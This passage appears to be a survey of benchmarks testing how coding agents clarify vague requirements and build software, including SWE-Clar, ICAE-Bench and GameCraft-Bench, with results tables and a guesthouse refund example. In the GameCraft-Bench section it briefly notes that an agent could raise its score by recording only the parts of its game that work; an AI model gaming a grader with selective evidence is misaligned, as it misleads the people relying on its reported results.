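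| Expert Nitpicker | 0.448 | 2.384 | 0.609 |
| Vague Requester | 0.177 | 0.549 | 0.433 |
| Mind Changer | 0.208 | 0.610 | 0.439 |

The Expert Nitpicker gave the models most of its information in the first few rounds. The Vague Requester gave them little in any round, so they tended to keep asking questions for more rounds. The Mind Changer often gave new information only after several rounds, so a model that stopped early would have missed it. GPT-5.6 Sol kept about 80% of its ReqAlign score with the two harder users, while Qwen3 kept only about half.

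### From the document to the code

Asking questions improved the documents of all six models. Average ReqAlign rose from 0.212 without questions to 0.494 with them, and BERTScore F1 rose from 0.664 to 0.712. The small rise in BERTScore shows why overall similarity is a weak test of a specification. Two documents can have almost identical wording even if one specifies a £75 refund and the other a £100 refund.

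The researchers then had Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, build the software from the vague goal alone, from a document written without asking questions, and from one written after asking them. They used the original benchmarks' methods to score how the finished programs looked and behaved.

| Tasks | Vague goal | Document without questions | Document after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
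| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Writing a document helped even when the model had nobody to ask. It had to think through the details before coding, and some of its guesses were presumably right. For apps and websites, answers to the model's questions added more improvement than the document did by itself. No run used the original full document, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining shortfall came from missing requirements and how much from poor programming.

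Chen and colleagues also tested Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on their own and inside Claude Code and Codex. These coding-agent *harnesses*, also called scaffolds, made the models' questions more productive with all three kinds of user but generally made the documents worse. With the Expert Nitpicker, ReqAlign fell by 15.2% for Opus 5 and 24.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers suggest having the bare model write the specification and then giving it to the coding agent. Their coding experiment followed this order but didn't compare it with letting Codex write its own document, so it doesn't show how much separating the two steps helps.

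Some of the 193 requirements may be details that a client wouldn't care about. The model that wrote the documents could draw on reference code, which contains many choices that a programmer made freely. If a document specifies a blue button because the original program had one, ReqAlign counts a green button as a contradiction. ReqAlign also uses the original document when scoring the Mind Changer, so if the user moved away from that document, a model that correctly followed the change would lose marks.

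### Clients who refuse an interview

ReqClarifyBench's simulated users can be vague, but they will take part in a long interview. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user who won't take part in one, modelled on SWE-chat's Expert Nitpicker. This user is given the detailed instructions for 75 tasks, 25 each from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and a set of refactoring tasks.

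This user starts with a short, vague request and approves almost any reasonable plan. If the agent sends several unrelated questions together, the user answers one or replies "one thing at a time". Each time the agent submits code, the user inspects it and asks for one correction, until the code matches the instructions. The original tests then determine whether the work passes.

The researchers also included a neutral user, who gives the requirements when the agent asks. In one of these conversations, the user put the whole specification in the first message.

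| Model | Full instructions, no user | Neutral user | Busy user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

When the researchers averaged these busy-user results with a second set, in which a different model played the user, Opus 4.8 resolved 26.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 resolved 24.7%. The conversations also made the work more expensive. GPT-5.5 cost $9.84 per task with the busy user and $2.78 with full instructions.

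The two strongest models had already lost most of their advantage with the neutral user, before the user became difficult. GPT-5.5 lost 18.7 of its 22.7 points at that stage, and Opus 4.8 lost 21.4 of its 28.0. Gradual disclosure therefore explains only a small part of the drop. The simulated user may have lost some exact details when it paraphrased the instructions, and strict tests penalise that heavily. Each of the 75 tasks is worth 1.3 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

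Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify the causes of 287 failures. Forgotten requirements and coding mistakes each made up about a third of the labels, and misunderstandings or bad assumptions made up about 14%. In another 12%, the user had never mentioned the requirement, which is a fault in the benchmark. In one case of a forgotten requirement, the user had told the agent early on to notify a program when its subscription ended. When the agent later added a way to replace one subscriber with another, it left out the notification.

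Having the agent update the specification and rerun its checks after every correction should prevent some of these failures. If the guesthouse owner decides in week two that August bookings are non-refundable, the agent has to change requirements 1 and 2 and ask whether staff can still waive the rule. An agent that only edits the refund code could easily leave requirement 3 working as before. Raghavendra and colleagues had agents save an initial plan but didn't test whether maintaining a specification helps.

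### Corrections from recorded sessions

For *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched 11,260 recorded sessions between real users and coding agents. They kept 109 in which the user's goal was clear and they could restore the code and judge the result. A simulated user follows the original user's intentions and the conditions under which that person sent messages. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user either sends a message or stays silent. Human judges who compared simulated and real sessions mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

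A language model scores the final code against a fixed list of weighted goals, and an attempt passes if it scores at least 0.85. Another measure, *User Correction*, counts each explicit correction as 1 and each hint that something might be wrong as 0.2.

Of the seven models, Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate, at 63%, with a User Correction score of 1.38 per task. MiniMax 2.7 had the lowest pass rate, at 40%, with a score of 2.17. Across all seven, pass rate and User Correction had a correlation of −0.92. Some of that correlation is expected, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct.

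Even the best agent therefore needed more than one correction on a typical task, although the researchers chose sessions with clear goals. The results don't show how many of those corrections an early question could have prevented. As *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) points out, the simulated user keeps the content and order of the recorded messages, so an agent that asks a question the original agent didn't ask may not get a useful answer. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method covers few ambiguous or open-ended tasks, a category that would include most requests for new software.

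### How much to ask at the start

These studies are evidence against trying to settle every requirement in one opening interview, but not against asking questions early. Clients in the SWE-Clar jobs disclosed most of the missing requirements in the first quarter of the conversation, and asking questions before coding clearly improved the software in ReqClarifyBench. Raghavendra and colleagues instructed their user to notice most requirements only after seeing code, so their results show how agents cope with such clients, but not how common those clients are.

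A sensible compromise is to start with the few questions whose answers affect the most code, write the remaining guesses into the specification as assumptions, and build something the client can look at early. What the agent does next depends on the client:

- A busy client may answer one question and leave the rest. The agent should ask about cancellation deadlines before it asks how to word the confirmation email. If the owner replies "your call", the specification should record that she left the decision to the agent, so that nobody later mistakes it for her own requirement.
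- A vague client may say that refunds should be "fair". Asking for more detail may produce another vague answer. It is probably easier for the owner to choose between cases, such as whether someone who cancels the night before gets nothing, half or everything.
- A client who changes course needs the agent to replace the old requirement and check it against the others. If the agent merely adds the new rule at the end, the specification contradicts itself.

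### Tools that write the specification first

Several tools include a step for writing a specification, an approach that developers call *spec-driven development*. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the best-known ones organize the work. In GitHub's Spec Kit, the agent works in four stages, writing a specification, a technical plan, a list of tasks and then the code. Amazon's Kiro keeps requirements, design and tasks in separate files.

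Spec Kit also has a "constitution", a file of principles for the whole project. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), Kiro writes its requirements in EARS, a set of sentence templates. Requirement 5 would read, "When the guesthouse cancels a booking, the site shall refund the full price." The template makes each trigger and result explicit, but the agent can't tell from it whether the amount is right.

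Planning modes are a lighter option. In Claude Code's version, the agent normally reads the project and proposes a plan but can't edit the code until the user approves. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that a plan also list the decisions people still have to make and the evidence that will show each result is right. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files that developers had saved with their code. It found that the most common contents were steps, file locations and tests, and it found no clarification of requirements.

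*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest independent study. It draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and an analysis of Reddit discussions and 266 active public projects. An estimated 82% of the specifications in those projects describe new features. Interviewees usually fixed bugs by instructing the agent directly, which is consistent with bug reports leaving less undecided than requests for new features.

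Most interviewees thought that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models. Some found that reading the agent's draft showed them what they hadn't yet decided. One team on Reddit reported that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. The team said it "couldn't prove it improved the code".

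Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications in 114 public projects using criteria from the same ISO standard and the tools' own guidance. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of the saved changes in the top-scoring third of projects and 20.4% in the bottom third. The better-specified projects also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3, so they may have had a smaller share of bug fixes for other reasons. The researchers treat the result only as a hypothesis to test.

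Results from controlled experiments are more mixed. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes large differences in correctness to whether people wrote out requirements before coding with ChatGPT, though the thinking involved may have helped as much as the text. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents fixing bugs first had to write a formal specification and prove that their code met it. Their best resolve rate was 85.6%, compared with 85.0% without this step. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the rate rose to between 94.0% and 96.2%. Less than half of that gain came from learning which functions to change. An agent that misunderstands the request can write the same misunderstanding into its specification and then produce code that meets it.

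Some requirements are the same for almost every client, so an agent can be given them in writing from the start. Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, put a fixed 267-word set of rules in front of 50 programming tasks, one of which was a partial refund. One rule was never to charge a customer twice when a program repeats a request. All five models made fewer of the mistakes that the rules covered, and an independent security scanner found 11 serious or moderate problems, compared with 53 without the rules. However, Dhuri was testing his own template, and an agent given such rules would still need to find out what this guesthouse does with deposits.

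For that, someone who knows the business has to read the specification. Agarwal and colleagues found that most people who used these tools read only part of each specification or had another agent review it. They recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even when an agent writes everything else. The guesthouse owner might never finish reading 193 requirements, but she could probably check the seven refund amounts in a few minutes.

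## Building and accepting new software from an incomplete request

An agent can ask good questions, record the answers correctly and still deliver software that doesn't work. Few benchmarks start with an incomplete request and end by testing the finished program. Benchmarks that supply a full specification omit the questioning stage, and ReqClarifyBench concentrates on the requirements document. SWE-Clar, published in October 2026, tests the whole process on 100 commissions from Upwork.

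### How SWE-Clar runs a commission

Each task begins with an incomplete request and a workspace containing some files and data. It then proceeds in four steps:

1. The coding agent inspects the workspace and questions a simulated client, who holds the complete requirements. The agent may ask as many questions as it likes and decides when to stop.
2. A supervisor model checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it, and sends back any that are inaccurate, incomplete or too revealing.
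3. When the agent stops asking, the system saves everything it has learned and starts two separate runs from that point. In the first, the agent builds the software without further help from the client, and acceptance tests decide whether it passes.
4. In the second run, the agent answers three to seven questions about what the software must do. There are 512 questions across the 100 tasks. A judge model gives each answer 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly correct and 0 if it is wrong.

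Li and colleagues kept the runs separate because a question can reveal a requirement. An agent asked what happens when the guesthouse cancels a booking would know that the software needs a rule for this case.

The client answers narrow questions fully. If the agent asks for the whole specification, the client asks which part to discuss first. The supervisor asked for changes to 561 of the 4,418 replies it reviewed. About 300 of those were wrong as first drafted, and about 58 were still wrong in their final versions. The researchers don't report how many errors the supervisor missed in the other replies, so a few agents may have failed because the client misinformed them.

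### Results for nine models

A task counts as passed only if the software passes every acceptance test. The third column gives the average share of each task's requirements that the software met, and the fourth gives the score for answering questions. The cost covers only the coding agent's work.

| Model | Tasks passed | Requirements met | Question score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 88.5% | 87.5% | $5.39 |
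| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 87.2% | 84.0% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 86.7% | 84.3% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 84.4% | 78.1% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 85.9% | 81.3% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 82.4% | 76.8% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 82.2% | 76.9% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% | $0.10 |

With 100 tasks, each pass rate has a margin of error of about nine or ten points, so Astra's four-point lead over Opus 5 may be due to chance. Its 28-point lead over GLM-5.3 Flash is much too large to be explained that way.

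The models differ by about 11 percentage points in the share of requirements they met but by 28 points in the share of tasks they passed, because missing one requirement fails the whole task. If Astra had an independent 88.5% chance of meeting each of five requirements, it would pass about 54% of the tasks. It passed 67%, which suggests that its failures cluster in certain tasks, much as wrong guesses about one client tend to cluster.

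GPT-6 Astra also helped to build the benchmark. It picked out the requirements from the original conversations and helped to write the questions, tests and reference programs. Two reviewers with relevant industry experience cross-checked the tasks. Astra may still have an advantage, since it could interpret an unclear reply the same way it had interpreted the original conversation. The results don't show whether this happened. A second set of tasks, written with help from a different company's model, would be a fair check.

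### How much asking recovered

Li and colleagues tested two of the cheaper models under three conditions: with no client to ask, with the normal questioning phase, and with the complete requirements from the start.

| | No client | May ask questions | Complete requirements | Share of gap closed by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% | 81% |
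| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% | 76% |

Asking questions closed 62% of Luna's gap in tasks passed (43 of 69 points) and 81% of its gap in requirements met. The second figure is higher because each requirement met counts separately.

Even with complete requirements, Luna failed 25 tasks and Flash failed 29. Perfect questioning would therefore not have been enough for either model.

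### What the 6% measures

The tests depend on agreed interfaces as well as on what the client wants, and SWE-Clar withholds many interface details until the agent asks. The agent also doesn't get the project's README, the file that normally explains how to use a program, because it would reveal the answers. Luna's 6% is therefore not simply the share of commissions in which an agent that asks no questions guesses what the client wants.

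Suppose the guesthouse's site calculates every refund correctly but returns the amount in a field called `refund`, while the tests check for `refund_amount`. Every one of those tests would fail. The guesthouse owner would never see either name, and any programmer connecting another system to the site could fix the mismatch in a minute. Part of the drop to 6% must come from details like this, which no agent could reliably guess and most clients wouldn't care about.

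Interfaces can't account for everything, though. Without a client, Luna still met 37.5% of the requirements. The supplied starting files met none, so the agent could evidently work out many of the interfaces from the workspace. Being able to ask questions raised Luna's question score from 41.4% to 71.8%, and Flash's from 35.1% to 73.2%. The judge was told not to mark an answer down for omitting a repeated field name or an unrelated implementation detail, so both agents seem to have learned a good deal about how the software should behave.

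Li and colleagues could have separated the two effects by giving the agent every interface at the start and leaving it to guess the business rules, but they didn't run that condition. A pass rate near 6% would mean that misread intentions cause most of the failures, and a rate near 49% would mean that much of the benefit of asking came from learning names and formats.

The agent's instructions also tell it to find out how the client will use the software and what inputs and outputs the software needs. Like *Ambig-SWE*'s Interaction condition, SWE-Clar therefore measures how well an agent asks questions when told to, and doesn't show whether it would have noticed the gaps by itself.

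The tasks are also less open than a one-line request for a booking site. The researchers started with 122 candidate jobs and kept 100 that they could reproduce on a local machine without access to a client's accounts. Some tasks come with starter code that already runs, and Li and colleagues say that "greenfield", their term for the original projects, doesn't mean an empty folder. An agent can look up conventions in the starter code, which makes those tasks more like feature requests, so agents could well do worse when they start from an empty folder.

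### Where requirements get lost

The finished software can fail to meet a requirement because the agent never asked about it, misunderstood the answer, or understood the answer but wrote the wrong code. SWE-Clar provides some evidence on each cause.

Agents often stopped asking questions too early, even though they could have asked more. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. This measure is strict because a requirement missing even one important condition counts as undisclosed. Agents can also infer some requirements from the workspace, which is how they met about 80% to 90% of the requirements.

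Misunderstanding was less common. When the client had fully disclosed a requirement, the models still answered the question about it wrongly in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases and partially in another 2.4% to 14.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 31 wrong answers in all, but only about six were among the 201 requirements the researchers could match to a full disclosure. Most of its wrong answers therefore concerned something the client had not fully explained.

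Errors in the code mattered most for Astra, the strongest model. Astra had correctly explained, in the other run, about two thirds of the requirements it failed to meet. For Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, the share was about one third. Better questions would therefore probably help Luna more than Astra.

In one task, the software had to report an error for malformed historical data but return an empty result for valid but empty data. Luna explained this rule correctly, but the program it wrote began by converting its input into a list. This turned one kind of malformed data into a valid empty list, so the program reported no error.

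The opposite happened in another task, where Luna's answer left out what should happen when a search filter matches nothing, but its program handled the case correctly. A correct explanation shows that the agent had the information and could use it when asked about it. While building the software, the agent has to apply the rule unprompted. Turning each of the client's answers into a check before coding would prompt it to do so.

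### Asking first or asking throughout

SWE-Clar requires the agent to finish asking questions before it starts to build. Li and colleagues chose this order because clients may not be available throughout a long project, and because most of the missing requirements came up early in the original conversations. They also tried letting the agent ask and code in any order.

| Model | Tasks passed, asking first | Tasks passed, asking throughout |
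|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 26% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 13% |

The difference is surprisingly large, because an agent that can ask at any time could still choose to ask everything first. Luna passed 30 tasks when it asked first that it failed when it could ask throughout, and the reverse was true of seven. Both models also explained the requirements less accurately when they could ask throughout. The researchers suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with later answers. Alternatively, a separate questioning phase may make an agent ask more thoroughly, while an agent that can code from the start may soon focus on coding instead. Counting the questions in each arrangement would help decide between these explanations.

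The experiment is fairly good evidence for giving an agent a separate questioning phase, at least with models like the two tested. They had the lowest question scores of the nine models, although one of them matched Kimi K3 on tasks passed. The experiment is weak evidence against showing the client an early version, because SWE-Clar's client has fixed, complete requirements and learns nothing from seeing the software. A guesthouse owner, by contrast, might realise she needs a rule for groups only when she sees the booking page.

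### Rebuilding existing programs from vague requests

In July, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) published *ICAE-Bench*, a much larger test with 480 tasks from open-source projects in 12 programming languages. They first ran each project's own tests and kept only the projects that passed. From each working program, they produced a detailed requirements document and a set of test cases, then cut the document down to a short request like one from a non-technical manager. The documents average about 6,800 tokens and the requests 276.

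The coding agent may ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, and the user can only give answers prepared in advance. Each reply can cover up to three points, and the typical request omits slightly more than 20, so 16 questions could in principle uncover them all.

The table shows the share of test cases passed, overall and for two groups. "Examples" are cases the agent can obtain by asking, and "edge cases" are extra cases the researchers generated to test limits and unusual inputs.

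| Model | All cases | Examples | Edge cases | Hidden requirements uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 48.5% | 35.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.2% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.0% | 37.0% | 23.5% | 56.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.6% | 36.8% | 23.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.8% | 29.0% | 19.4% | 57.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 44.3% |

These scores give credit for each case a program passes. No model produced more than 13 programs that passed every case, so the best pass rate under SWE-Clar's rule would be below 3%. The models are older than most of those in SWE-Clar, and the original programs average about 35,500 lines, so the two benchmarks can't be used to measure how much harder one kind of request is than the other.

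ICAE-Bench's simulated client also wants the behaviour of one particular existing program, which is unusual. The benchmark counts any departure from that behaviour as a failure, even where the program's developers could freely have chosen something else. Opus 4.8 also helped to check the tasks by building each program from its full requirements document, so the leading model on each of the two benchmarks helped to construct that benchmark. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, GPT-5.5 came first.

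Several experiments on that subset suggest that uncovering more requirements doesn't reliably lead to better software. When Peng and colleagues added all the prepared answers to the vague request before the agent started, four of the six models still did worse than with the original, well-organised document. Changing the model that played the user raised the share of requirements GLM-5.1 uncovered from 63.8% to 75.2%, but lowered its score from 37.4% to 27.4%. Raising the question limit from 16 to 24 also increased the number of requirements uncovered, but didn't improve the score.

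Giving GLM-5.1 the example cases as test files had a much larger effect, raising its score from 37.4% to 61.8%. The agent could already have obtained the same examples by asking, so the researchers attribute the improvement to being able to run the tests and see what failed. That is plausible, but the files may also have included examples the agent hadn't asked for, and they would have shown it the exact input format. Either way, someone who commissions software can give the agent examples it can run, such as the seven refund checks in the booking site's specification.

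### Tests that accept any sound design

Acceptance tests should check what the program does and prescribe only the interfaces needed to check it. When ICAE-Bench converts the original projects' tests, it keeps those that check externally visible behaviour, drops those that depend on internal code, and replaces language-specific error messages with general categories. An agent can then rebuild a Java program in Python and still pass.

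The tests also need testing. Suppose the rule is that a guest who cancels a £200 booking exactly 48 hours before check-in gets £150 back. The tester specifies one interface, a command that takes the booking and the cancellation time and prints the refund. The tester then runs the test on three programs to check that it works.

| Program | Refund at exactly 48 hours | What the test should do |
|---|---|---|
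| The reference program | £150 | Accept |
| One with a different design, which stores amounts in pence and keeps no refund table | £150 | Accept |
| One that treats exactly 48 hours as too late | £75 | Reject |

The second program is correct, so it exposes tests that are too strict, such as one that would reject it for lacking a refund table in the database. Tests like the one in pylint-4551 that requires a helper function with a particular name are too strict in the same way. The third program exposes tests that check too little, such as one that would accept it after trying only a cancellation a week ahead.

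Li and colleagues made a reference program, an alternative program and a wrong program for every SWE-Clar task. The tests accepted the reference and alternative programs and rejected the wrong ones. This is a stronger check than confirming that the original solution passes, but each wrong program broke only one requirement, so the 100 wrong programs left roughly 410 of the 512 requirements without such a check. One alternative program per task also can't represent every reasonable design, particularly if its writer interpreted the requirements the same way as the writer of the reference.

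The request should normally include the interfaces. A tester who hides them learns whether the agent asks about them, but can no longer tell a misunderstood requirement from a wrong field name. Such details can matter a lot, as in ICAE-Bench, where the agent must supply a script that runs the tests. MiniMax M2.5 failed to do so in 189 of 480 projects, so its score of 0.8% reflects those failures as well as its ability to build software.

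### Letting a browser agent do the testing

Websites share a standard interface, the browser, so *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) tests web applications with a browser agent, a model that operates the page as a visitor would. The agent can check whether a guest can cancel a booking without knowing the button's name in the code.

*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most widely used tests of this kind. It has 101 requests for websites and 647 test cases, each with an action and its expected result. A browser agent tries each action and answers YES, PARTIAL or NO, and a PARTIAL counts as half a YES. The requests leave the technical choices to the coding agent because the researchers wanted them to resemble requests from people who can't program.

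Human testers checked the browser agent's verdicts on websites built by three models and agreed with 86.1% to 94.4% of them. The humans answered NO in 58% to 70% of cases, so a grader that always said NO would have agreed with them at least that often, which makes the agent's result less impressive. Agreement was lowest for the model whose websites passed most often. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison is worth repeating because current agents build much better websites than agents did in early 2025.

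Papers also use different graders for the same benchmark. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs its browser agent on the model that Lu and colleagues used and allows up to 15 actions per case. *WebViSE* (2026) uses one model to operate the browser and GPT-5.4 to give the score. The two papers' results may therefore differ even if the websites are equally good.

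*WebCraftBench* (2026) points out that a failed check can mean either that the website is broken or that the browser agent failed to navigate it. Vibe Code Bench counts a test as failed if the browser agent times out, so a slow agent can lower a working application's score. Fixed scripts avoid this problem. HTMLBench, the benchmark in *HTMLCure* (2026), uses scripts that perform the same clicks and checks every time. However, a script has to find the right button, and it can easily depend on how one developer built the page. According to *WebWorld* (2026), HTMLBench's scripts avoid relying on framework-specific details or hidden assumptions about the code.

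All these tests check only what someone has written down. Lu and colleagues tied every test case to a requirement in the request. They gave the model that wrote the requests an example, a site that sells hotel rooms and tickets and lets customers log in, place orders and cancel them. The example doesn't mention refunds, so a site that kept customers' money after they cancelled could pass every case tied to that request. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) criticises earlier website benchmarks for giving the agent a complete instruction and grading the result only once. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) instead gives the agent simulated users with vague or misleading requests and lets it ask for clarification.

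### Scoring with a rubric

Some requests, such as one for an enjoyable puzzle game, can't have an exact expected result. *MiniAppBench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 500 requests for small interactive applications. A browser agent explores each application freely and scores it on whether it fulfils the user's intention, how it looks and how it responds. Free exploration can reveal faults that no test case anticipated, but two runs may explore different parts of the same application. Zhang and colleagues report high agreement between the agent's scores and human judgement. The benchmark's *MiniApp Leaderboard* hides the evaluation references for 400 of the tasks so that developers can't build to them.

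*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the coding agent to demonstrate its own work, so the grader does not have to explore the game. The benchmark has 140 requests for games in Godot, a program for making games. The agent submits each game with recordings of keyboard and mouse input. The grader replays the recordings, and a model scores frames from the resulting videos against a hidden list of up to 24 items. The items describe what a player should see or be able to do and leave the design to the agent. The annotators built a rough version of each game to check that the items were achievable.

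The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 41.5%. An agent loses marks if it demonstrates its game badly. For example, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored zero on five tasks where its game ran but it submitted no recordings. An agent could also raise its score by recording only the parts of the game that work.

The judge was consistent, with standard deviations of 0.005 or less when it scored the same evidence ten times. On one model's games from three of the 15 genres, it gave somewhat higher scores than people did, averaging 26.0% compared with their 22.7%, and in one genre the difference was nearly nine points. *VibeGame* (2026) averages three passes of the judge, which reduces random variation but can't remove a bias toward high scores that all three share.

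Models seem less reliable when they judge the quality of code. Across 200 programs in ICAE-Bench, a model's scores for design quality correlated only 0.47 with the average human rating. The three human raters also agreed poorly with each other, so much of the problem may come from using a single number to rate "good design".

| Method | What the tester must decide first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
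| Scripted acceptance tests (SWE-Clar, ICAE-Bench) | Interfaces and exact results | Rejecting good software over a detail nobody specified |
| Browser agent with set cases (WebGen-Bench) | An action and its expected result | Mistaking the tester's error for a fault in the website |
| Browser agent that explores (MiniAppBench) | What each score means | Missing a fault because the agent never reached it |
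| Rubric applied to replayed input (GameCraft-Bench) | A list of things to look for | Accepting selective evidence or scoring too generously |

Most commissions need more than one of these. For the booking site, scripted tests suit the refund amounts, because a judge looking at screenshots could easily accept £100 where the rule gives £75. A browser agent can check whether a guest can find the cancellation page and use it on a phone, but a person should review any failed attempts before attributing them to the software. A rubric can help compare the appearance of several versions, but its score shouldn't be averaged with the refund test results. GameCraft-Bench's default weights give 35% to art and presentation and only 15% to core mechanics. With those weights, an attractive site could score well while refunding guests the wrong amount.
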